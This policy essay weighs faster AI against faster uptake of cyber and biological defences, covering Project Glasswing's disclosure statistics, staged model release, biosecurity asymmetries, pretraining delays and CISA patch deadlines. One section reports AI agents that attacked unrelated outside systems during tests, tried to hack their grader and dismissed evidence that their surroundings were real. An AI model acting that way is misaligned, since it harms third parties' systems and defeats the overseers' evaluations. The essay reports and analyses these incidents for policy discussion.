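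However, slow lawmaking also delays any rules that would keep faster AI safe, which weakens it as a reason for speeding up AI. Amodei concludes that governments should act sooner and with binding force. Some uptake policies also avoid the problem. CISA set its three-day patch limit without a new act of Congress, and an order to fix flaws that attackers are already using does not depend on predicting what the next model will do. One could test the argument by comparing the date each policy first changed behaviour with the date attackers first had the abilities it was meant to counter.

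### Giving defenders the strongest models first

Staged release is meant to keep the benefits of faster AI while reducing some of the risk. A developer gives a new model to vetted defenders, and to the public later or with more restrictions. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the security company Palo Alto Networks were among those using the model privately to find and patch flaws in their own software.

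OpenAI's version, Trusted Access for Cyber, gives basic access to someone who wants to check their own code, while an organisation that protects thousands of others can get a more capable model that refuses fewer requests. Users of more powerful models must meet stricter requirements, which include identity checks, legal commitments, monitoring and promises to report abuse. OpenAI can reduce or cut off a user's access if it detects abuse. It has gone further in biology. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* describes a model that the company trained not to refuse advanced biology questions, with control over who gets access as the main safeguard. A careless partner or a stolen account could therefore do more damage than with an ordinary chatbot.

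Supporters prefer giving defenders early access to a new model over general release, which would give attackers the same abilities on the same day. A month's head start lets a browser's makers fix the flaws the model finds before attackers can search for them with a similar tool. Supporters also prefer early access to delay, because flaws that defenders haven't looked for will still be there when a rival's model finds them.

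Opinions differ on how many defenders should have access to strong models. OpenAI argues against limiting them to a few approved partners, because it thinks the aim should be to raise security across society. Wider access reaches more of the organisations that need help, but it also creates more chances for a leak.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, calls the early access to Mythos an "ad hoc success" in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*. It worked because one company chose to act responsibly, and nothing required other companies to do the same. The government then had to improvise when Anthropic released a related model, Fable, to the public. The Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic withdrew it worldwide, and the department later lifted its restrictions. SecureBio wants independent biological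 tests for any model that the US government buys or uses, a safe harbour for developers who test early and act on the results, and one national standard for access.

Those changes would make staged release more dependable but would not speed up vaccine production. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think software defenders might have needed only a few weeks. Vaccines, stockpiles and safer buildings take much longer to put in place, so they recommend starting before a dangerous model exists, with measures much like those on the Institute for Progress's biosecurity list. Amodei, too, thinks attackers have a strong advantage in biology.

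In biology, an eight-month lead covers only a small part of a seven-year drug approval, though emergency authorisation can shorten the wait. The lead also ends permanently if anyone publishes a comparable model for download, because nobody can recall the copies. For software, staged release can be judged by the share of users who installed the fixes before attackers had a similar model. For biology, the test is whether a countermeasure designed with early access reaches a stockpile in time. Until one does, stockpiles have to rely on existing products.

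## What stronger models have added to defence, and where it stalls

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos to selected defenders but not the public, is the closest thing so far to a test of whether AI capability or slow uptake limits software defence. About 50 partner organisations searched their own code with the first version, Mythos Preview. Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, and reported flaws to their maintainers. Some partners fixed far more flaws than before, but most of the findings in the open-source projects are still waiting for someone to check or repair them. If capability were the main limit, a much stronger flaw-finder should have led to many more fixes in both groups.

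### How far the open-source findings got

Each finding begins as a candidate, Anthropic's term for any distinct crash or suspected flaw that its models find. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it, rates its severity and writes a report for the project. Some maintainers ask for findings without this check, which Anthropic sends directly. Anthropic (2026) publishes the totals on a dashboard, next to a ledger of every finding it has reported or plans to report. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, has audited both.

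| | 22 May 2026 | Early September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Patched, on the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked fixed, in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |

Coopersmith (2026) copied the May totals to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The September column relies on *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), and that column's number of reports is the sum of the ledger entries that Garrity counted as disclosed or fixed.

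Maintainers patched three or four of these flaws a day throughout, even though by November they had received more than twice as many reports as in September. New candidates rose from about 30 a day before September to roughly 200 a day after it, which partly reflects how much scanning Anthropic chose to pay for.

Work piles up first at the checking stage. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 candidate bugs by 22 May, leaving 21,119 that nobody outside Anthropic had examined, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). In June, Garrity estimated in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to clear its backlog at the pace it was then working. By 2 November the firms had reviewed 6,376, but the number awaiting review had grown to about 31,600. Anthropic also has many confirmed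 flaws it has lacked the capacity to report.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, already described progress as limited by the work of checking and reporting vulnerabilities and writing patches, rather than by finding the vulnerabilities. This carries some weight because the company has good reason to advertise what its model can do. These delays occur before users have a patch to install, so a deadline for installing patches would not shorten them.

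### Why the ledger has a third as many fixes as the dashboard

In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity compares the ledger's 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, a rate of about 0.6%. The ledger had gained only 15 fixes since September, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates.

Anthropic offered an explanation in May, when the numbers were even lower. Security researchers usually give a software maker 90 days before they publish a flaw, and most of the reports were newer than that. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the company thought it was undercounting fixes. It also conceded that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down. The company had not replied to questions about the November audit when *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*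 (Poireault, 2026) reported on the audit.

The 0.6% figure understates how often maintainers fix the findings they receive, because most candidates have never reached them. Of the 5,087 findings they have received, the dashboard lists 629 as patched, or about one in eight.

However, the 90-day argument has weakened since May. By November, all 1,596 reports that Anthropic had sent by 22 May were more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches came from that first batch, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of it. Some of the reports were probably wrong, because 1,129 had gone out without an outside check, so maintainers could not have been expected to patch every one. Still, a shortage of maintainers' time explains the November figures better than the 90-day window does.

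The two records give similar counts of the findings Anthropic has reported, but different counts of the findings maintainers have fixed. Anthropic has not explained the difference, which is probably partly due to delay. The dashboard counts a fix when a patch lands, but the ledger does not show the project or the type of flaw until the disclosure period ends, which Anthropic generally sets at about 45 days after a patch. Garrity also found that the company updates the ledger rarely and in bulk.

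Delay cannot fully explain the gap, though. The dashboard already had 421 patches in early September, and by 2 November all of them were more than 45 days old, yet the ledger had only 217. Unannounced fixes may account for some of the rest, since Anthropic uses Claude to search for those. The ledger also seems incomplete because VulnCheck attributes 442 CVEs to Anthropic, although a CVE doesn't prove that anyone has fixed the flaw. The dashboard's 629 therefore seems closer to the true total than 217, but both numbers are small.

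In June, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy" about so many flaws with so few patches, and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. The ledger has since made more of those details public, but there are still two official numbers for how many flaws maintainers have fixed.

### Repeats, withdrawals and inflated severity

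VulnCheck found 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries in the November ledger, up from two duplicates and 245 withdrawals in September. Garrity treats the duplicates as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic's findings sat in a queue.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate differently, as a finding in the ledger that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. A withdrawn entry may be a retraction, a flaw that somebody already knew about, or an entry that Anthropic replaced after editing the details. On these definitions, the duplicates are evidence of poor sorting more than of others finding the bugs first. Others did find some bugs first, as 18 of the findings public by September had patches that were older than Anthropic's report.

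The definitions also explain how the share of reviewed findings that firms judged real could rise to 94.2% while duplicates multiplied, which had puzzled Garrity. The firms count a finding as real even if it repeats a known one or the maintainers never intend to fix it, so the rate can be high even when a lot of work is wasted.

Maintainers had to deal with some of that waste. By October Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to projects that had asked for them, according to Poireault. The November dashboard lists 3,225, after the company stopped counting duplicates and some findings it had withdrawn. If the two figures measure the same thing, around a third of those reports were duplicates or mistakes.

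Claude also rates flaws as more serious than maintainers do. Among the September findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The outside firms' ratings are much closer to Claude's, and on the November dashboard the two matched exactly on 88% of 1,868 findings. That sample probably leans towards agreement, because Anthropic prioritises reporting serious flaws. Maintainers also know things that a model may not, such as whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. Inflated ratings do harm when overloaded people use severity to decide what to fix first.

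Experience with Anthropic's reports varies widely between projects. The developers of curl, a data-transfer tool included in many other products, received 45. Of the 34 they had published by early November, they had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had nine still to assess. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which maintains widely used encryption software, said the reports were "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people" (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*). Penetration testers, who look for weaknesses by attacking systems with permission, checked 97 serious findings across 48 projects. They judged 85 fit to report, 11 real but already known or repeated, and one invalid.

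Those 97 came from an early version of OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic launched in October. Anthropic wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings. The new service sends the model's reports straight to projects that sign up, without starting a 90-day clock. This removes the wait for outside reviewers, but maintainers have to validate the reports themselves. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service only for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, so the projects furthest behind benefit least.

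### Where fixing kept pace

Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Because the two versions are closely related and maintained by the same organisation, this is the best single piece of evidence that a stronger model can add protection quickly. However, some of the increase may have come from Mozilla searching harder the second time.

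Companies that patched their own code with Claude fixed even more flaws without using Mythos. Claude Security is a tool that scans a customer's code and proposes fixes. In the three weeks after Anthropic released it, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Open-source maintainers had by then patched 97 of the findings Anthropic had sent them. The weaker model therefore led to over twenty times as many fixes, which counts against the view that defenders mainly need a stronger one.

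Anthropic attributes the difference largely to ownership. A company can change its own code without asking anyone, but someone who finds a flaw in another group's project has to convince that group the flaw is real, keep it secret and wait for the group to act.

Paid staff also matter. Mozilla can move engineers from new features to security for a month, but a volunteer with a day job has no other staff to move. Anthropic says a serious bug takes two weeks to patch on average. At that rate, a small team that receives 30 reports would need more than a year to patch them one at a time.

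The third difference is how a fix reaches users. Firefox installs updates automatically on most computers, and a cloud company that repairs its own servers protects every customer at once. Mythos also found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices, that would let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. The maintainers have patched it, but device makers still have to build the new version into their products and get it to customers. Anthropic's dashboard counts the flaw as patched whether or not they do.

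These successes may be better than typical. In the first month, Anthropic and its partners found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, for instance, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. But Anthropic gave no total for how many the partners had fixed.

### A hundred thousand public flaws

Open-source findings are a small part of a much larger rise in published vulnerabilities. VulnCheck counted 100,222 published in 2026 by 13 November. A second tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in the whole of 2025, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Abdullahi's *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026) also reports that the year's total has passed 100,000. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers thinks AI-assisted searching accounts for most of the increase. By November, Schneier had come to accept the size of the change, writing "It is a new world out there"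 in *AI Vulnerability Finding* (2026).

The total counts flaws that people have found and catalogued, most of which existed before anyone looked, so a higher count can be good news if patches follow. Attackers use only about 1.4% of published flaws, and VulnCheck says that share has stayed stable. But a stable share of a doubled total still means about twice as many flaws under attack, and VulnCheck had recorded 1,363 exploited flaws for 2026 by mid-November. Defenders who can identify the exploited flaws in time can safely leave many of the others for later.

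Patching this many flaws is expensive. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July release alone, and that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch bugs that Mythos had found. Bank insiders said in May that they were sometimes patching flaws within days that might once have waited weeks, and that they might have to take systems offline more often, according to ARY News' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes*. Hurried patching is also a suspected cause of some of November's outages. Large banks can hire people to work through the backlog, but smaller banks have trouble paying even for the AI.

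The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, noted in the spring that the rate of security reports to the open-source project curl had doubled over the year before Mythos appeared. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, on the code-hosting site GitHub, and has kept its private channel for high and critical ones. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, hopes that more people will help to assess and fix the minor flaws, which made up over 90% of submissions in recent years. Attackers can read the public reports too, so the change carries some risk.

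Nobody knows how long the wave will last. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, said in November that he saw signs of a peak. Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, warned the same month that much worse was a few months away.

### What the withheld model contributed

Chauvin, Barry and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Mythos for the research group Epoch AI in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* They concluded that Mythos was a real leap in writing exploits, about seven months ahead of the trend. They could not tell how much better it was at finding flaws in practice, because spending on the search surged as published findings rose. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

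Mythos was therefore furthest ahead in a skill that helps attackers directly. The same skill can also help defenders check reports, which is where their work is stuck. Arapov said that an engineer can verify a report straight away when it arrives with a working exploit. Better exploits could shorten the queue if Anthropic's reports regularly included them.

The surge in discovered vulnerabilities doesn't depend on Mythos. The 442 CVEs that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic are about 0.5% of the year's total, and most of the rest came from people using other tools. The security company AISLE found one OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic says that many generally available models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. This helps the case for uptake, whose supporters want organisations to use the models they can already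 buy. Supporters of faster AI can reply that those models are very recent. On CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, language models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

Garrity adds that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities. One was in Ghost, a publishing platform, and let strangers read its database without logging in. Garrity takes the low number as evidence against the alarm at the launch. It could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, as Anthropic intended. At the general exploitation rate of 1.4%, about six would have been exploited. But many of the 442 have not been public long enough to judge, because the median gap between publication and first exploitation was 80 days in the first half of 2026.

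### AI that writes the patch

The obvious next step is for AI to fix the flaws, and Anthropic has moved partway there. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that Claude Security scans could run on Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The tool returns each flaw with a suggested patch, which a person must review and approve before anyone can apply it. Anthropic also offered $35 million in credits for open-source security, partly for projects that automate scanning and patching in ways others can copy.

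The 2,100 patches from May remain the most useful result of this kind. They show that people will accept many AI-written fixes to code they own. The total was reported without a comparison group, a count of patches that broke something, or a measure of the staff time each one took. It also covers only changes to the customer's code, and neither Claude Security nor OSS Scanner installs anything on the machines of the software's users.

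Anthropic's dashboard could show whether AI is removing the bottleneck by itself. The unreviewed pile would have to shrink without an increase in reviewers, and maintainers would have to fix most of the reports older than 90 days, compared with at most 39% of the May batch. Projects like curl would also have to reject far fewer reports, because otherwise Anthropic may have shrunk its pile only by passing the review work on to them.

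Even then, a newer model might not be the cause. A better trial would randomly assign open-source projects that want help to receive plain reports, reports with patches that last year's model wrote and tested, or reports with patches that the newest model wrote and tested. If maintainers released fixes equally fast with either model's patches, the gain would come from wider use of existing tools. If only the newest model's patches sped them up, that would be strong evidence in favour of faster AI progress. If neither helped much, the problem would be a shortage of people willing and authorised to accept changes. The trial would also have to track whether the fixes reach users, for instance with download counts like those Sonatype keeps for Log4j.

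## What risk faster AI adds

Faster AI can add risk in three ways: attackers gain the same abilities as defenders, everyone has less time to prepare for the next model, and AI systems may do harm that nobody asked for. Withholding a model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos, makes misuse harder. It does much less to prevent misbehaviour by the model, which can happen inside a developer's own tests, as it did several times in 2026.

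### Attackers with the same tools

Amodei cites Anthropic's September 2026 threat report on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. Such reports show that some attackers use AI, but not how much extra damage it lets them do. A company can monitor its own accounts, but it cannot see what attackers do with models they have downloaded, or know which attackers would have succeeded without AI.

A more direct measure is the time between a flaw's public disclosure and the first known attack that uses it. VulnCheck's median for the first half of 2026 was 80 days, but that covers only the small share of flaws that attackers ever use. A median also hides the most dangerous cases, such as Log4Shell, which attackers were probing within hours. Because a single median cannot show a trend, it does not establish whether AI has shortened the gap. CISA has warned that AI may do so, but that is a forecast.

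The number of flaws under attack roughly doubled, which is better evidence of a growing problem. Attackers almost certainly had to work faster, buy more help or automate to do this, but VulnCheck's figures do not show which.

It is also unclear whether better tools help attackers more than defenders in the long run. According to *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, simple models of cyberattacks suggest that growing investment favours attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. To see why, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders search it independently with equally good tools. Each side finds a share *p* of the flaws, and a share *u* of the defenders' fixes reaches users. Attackers then know about 100 × *p* × (1 − *u* × *p*) flaws that they can still use.

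| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if every fix reaches users | Usable flaws if half the fixes do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | about 10 |
| 50% | 25 | about 38 |
| 90% | 9 | about 50 |

Better tools hurt defenders at first and then help them if every fix reaches users, but they keep making things worse if only half of the fixes do. The table overstates the risk in two ways, because two similar models would probably find many of the same flaws and defenders may get the model first. It also understates the risk, because an attacker often needs only one flaw. Still, faster discovery is much riskier where patches arrive slowly, as they do in many open-source projects.

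Other effects are harder to put into a formula. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways AI may change cyber conflict and concludes that no single answer covers them all.

### Why biology favours the attacker

In August 2025, the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, published an analysis of attack and defence in biology by Casey Aveggio and colleagues. They found five asymmetries, four of which favour the attacker, according to the blog post *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*.

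- **Choice of threat.** An attacker picks one pathogen. Defenders have to prepare for more than 1,500 known ones, as well as altered versions of them.
- **Cost.** Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Billions of vaccine doses cost billions, and governments must keep paying for stockpiles and staff in years without an attack.
- **Failure.** Attackers can fail repeatedly and try again, but missing one pathogen could mean a pandemic.
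- **Speed.** A released pathogen copies itself from person to person. Someone has to develop, test, approve, make and deliver a vaccine.
- **Access.** This one favours defenders, who can work openly with more money, better laboratories and published science. Cheaper biotechnology and AI could weaken the advantage.

Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, uses these asymmetries to explain why a tool that helps both sides equally can still favour attack. His example in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* is protein-design software, which can help make a treatment or make a disease worse about equally easily. But defenders must then run trials and manufacture the treatment, while a pathogen can spread without either. Faster design therefore saves defenders a smaller share of their total time than it saves attackers.

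The argument does not apply to every biological tool. Moulange thinks software that traces an engineered pathogen to the laboratory that made it helps defenders and gives attackers no advantage. The argument is also strongest for contagious diseases, since a toxin does not spread from one victim to the next.

AI can also weaken existing defences. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Moulange described how Microsoft researchers used existing AI tools to redesign a known toxin on a computer. Their designs got past the screening that companies use to catch dangerous DNA orders. The team did not make the toxin, so nobody knows whether the altered versions would work. Supporters of uptake want to spread screening, among other defences, and this result means it will also need updating.

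Arnold and Mauroni (2026) argue in *Possible Is Not Plausible* that nightmare scenarios have distorted policy on unconventional weapons. History supports their scepticism, since terrorist groups have rarely tried to build biological weapons, and the best-known attempts, by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and by al-Qaeda, largely failed. Moulange agrees that few people want to cause mass harm, but says a current AI system could help with some of the mistakes those groups made. If he is right, past failures are a poor guide to the future, although a shortage of willing attackers would still keep the risk down.

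### What happened when novices used AI in a laboratory

Laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, which people learn on the job and not from textbooks. SecureBio wrote the Virology Capabilities Test to measure this knowledge with questions about why particular experiments went wrong. Moulange reports that virologists scored 22% on questions in their own specialities. Teams of experts scored about 40%, and the best AI model of early 2025 about 45%.

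*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work. The study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks of access to a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 had the internet without AI. The models ran without the safety filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

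Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. AI made no significant difference to any single task either. The difference came closest to significance in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05).

The trial is stronger evidence against a huge effect than against a moderate one, because so few people finished. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, meaning AI made success less likely, to 2.62. People with AI also got further through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI group's opinion of AI fell over the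 eight weeks.

These results probably differ from those of the written test because the test gives a model a well-described problem, while a beginner has to notice what has gone wrong and know what to ask. Models also often suggested incorrect sequences and materials for one of the harder tasks. Both problems may go away as models improve and people get better at using them. The trial also did not measure how much AI would help a trained biologist.

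Anthropic's assessments of its 2026 models are more worrying than the trial. In September, *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* treated that model as having reached the company's lower risk threshold, which concerns help with known chemical or biological weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Companies decide partly by judgement whether a model has reached a threshold, so a repeat of the Hong trial with current models would be stronger evidence.

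*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently disclosed five cases in which people hid their countries while asking Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. This doesn't prove bad intent, because a legitimate scientist in a country where Claude is unavailable would have the same reason to hide it.

### Less time to get ready

Amodei believes AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps build its successors. If so, a government with a four-year plan for vaccine factories may have only two years before it needs them. The shorter timeline would matter less to software defenders, who may need only weeks to prepare.

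In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) argues for building several layers of defence before it is certain that AI is useful for biological weapons. Scientists recently produced the viruses in the title with AI's help. Moulange describes an earlier experiment in which a model designed working viruses that infect only bacteria.

According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), a RAND report from August 2026 sets out nine measures against AI-assisted biological attacks and presents public health preparedness as a way to deter attackers. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) builds a framework around that idea. An attacker who expects doctors to detect and contain an outbreak quickly has less to gain from starting one. Faster AI progress would make this preparation more valuable but leave less time for it.

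### AI agents that broke into outside systems

In the most serious incident of 2026, which led to the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets they had not been asked to attack, including some unrelated to the task. The agents also tried to hack the system that was grading them, and some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small.

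Amodei worries about what a more capable swarm with the same faults could do. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months it might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei runs an AI company and wants regulation, and there is no published calculation behind the dollar figure. The incident does show that the agents were both able and inclined to attack strangers' systems.

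Other companies have had milder cases. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in any of the four. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

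Some remedies don't depend on the pace of AI progress. Developers can check that a test environment is cut off from the internet, and outside organisations can patch their systems, which makes them harder for both criminals and stray agents to enter. But a stronger model may be better at escaping, and it can do more damage once it is out. Developers also learn from incidents, which is one reason Amodei thinks today's models are worth studying for longer. Outsiders cannot calculate how often such incidents happen without knowing how many similar tests passed without trouble.

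### How much risk a short delay removes

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the stored numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He may extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic has also moved more than 100 technical staff from developing stronger models to alignment and related work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

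Lifland and the AI Futures Project estimate that the six-week delay to one Anthropic training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Their model assumes that Anthropic's other research continues, so the company keeps improving its methods during the delay. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly better model to develop its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran both lengths through the AI Futures Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). A waiting period has more effect than a single delayed run because it applies to each new model.

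| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
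| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Lifland's figures for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. All six estimates come from the same family of models, so their rough agreement does not independently confirm them. Lifland also says the uncertainty is wide. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays stay short because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

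Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him pointing out that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He can be right even if Lifland is too, because Anthropic may lose much of its lead over a competitor in six weeks while barely changing when somebody builds a dangerous model. Commenters on the same post disagree about how much Anthropic gives up. One points to the researchers it moved to safety work, and another wonders whether the pause fills a natural gap between training stages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

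Converting days into risk requires a guess about how much each day reduces the risk. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the danger. Suppose one extra year would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 8%, and that every day of it counts equally. Three days would then remove about 0.016 percentage points, or one chance in 6,000, and 126 days would remove about 0.7 points, or one chance in 145. The 10% and 8% figures are invented, and the results depend on them.

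The calculation also leaves out what the company does with the time. If Anthropic used the six weeks to stop a rival from stealing its weights, that could remove more risk than the two or three days of delay.

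## Do binding patch deadlines make networks safer?

Patch deadlines are the most direct policy for speeding the uptake of software defences. The United States has set them for its own agencies since 2015, and the results are fairly good evidence that deadlines make agencies patch sooner. The evidence that deadlines reduce break-ins is much weaker.

### From thirty days to three

The Department of Homeland Security has the legal power to issue binding operational directives, and CISA, an agency within the department, now writes them. The directives do not cover national security systems or certain systems that the military and intelligence agencies run (CISA, *BOD 26-04*, 2026).

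The 2015 directive, BOD 15-01, gave agencies 30 days to fix critical flaws that the department found by scanning their internet-facing systems. BOD 19-02 cut that to 15 days in April 2019 and added a 30-day limit for flaws rated "high", the next level down. Both directives relied on severity scores, which estimate how much damage a flaw could do but not whether attackers are using it.

In November 2021, CISA's *BOD 22-01* based patch deadlines on actual attacks instead, by setting up the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. A flaw qualifies if it has a CVE identifier, there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and there is a clear remedy such as a patch from the maker. CISA's reasons were that attackers had used fewer than 4% of known flaws, and that some of the worst attacks had combined several flaws with only middling severity scores. Agencies got two weeks to fix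 most listed flaws, and six months for those with identifiers from before 2021. CISA granted no waivers, and agencies had to remove from their networks any machine they could not fix in time.

That two-week limit was the same for a flaw on a public login page and one on an internal machine that few people could reach. BOD 26-04, issued on 10 June 2026, replaced both earlier directives. It keeps the catalog but sets the time limit by four questions:

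- Can outsiders reach the machine over a public network such as the internet?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can attackers automate every step of an attack, from finding targets to breaking in?
- Does a successful attack give total control of the software, or only partial control?

CISA answers the last three for each flaw. Agencies have to answer the first for each of their machines.

### How the four answers set the time limit

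The four answers can combine in 16 ways. CERT/CC, a security research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the limit for each combination in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

| | Partial control, not automatable | Partial control, automatable | Total control, not automatable | Total control, automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in KEV, not exposed | Next upgrade | 60 days | Next upgrade | 60 days |
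| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days and check | 3 days and check |

"Next upgrade" means the agency can wait until the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. "Check" means forensic triage, in which staff look for signs that an attacker got in before they installed the patch.

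The three-day limit applies to any flaw that meets at least three of the four conditions, but published summaries disagree about this. Several illustrate the limit with a flaw that meets all four, which makes it sound rarer than it is. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), from a company that sells vulnerability scanners, makes it sound more common by saying that a listed flaw giving total control always gets three days. If such a flaw meets neither of the other conditions, the limit is actually 14 days. The forensic check applies only if the flaw is listed, gives total control and meets at least one of the other two conditions.

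The deadlines are counted in calendar days. According to ENKVA's *CISA's BOD 26-04 rewrites the KEV patch clock* (2026), a newsletter for IT contractors, the clock starts when CISA lists the flaw or the agency finds it on a machine, whichever comes first. The deadline can change, for instance if staff take the machine off the internet.

The directive required agencies to revise their policies immediately and their procedures by 7 August, and they must meet the limits in the table from 7 December 2026. CISA began giving catalog entries three-day deadlines well before then.

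### The Ivanti Sentry flaw

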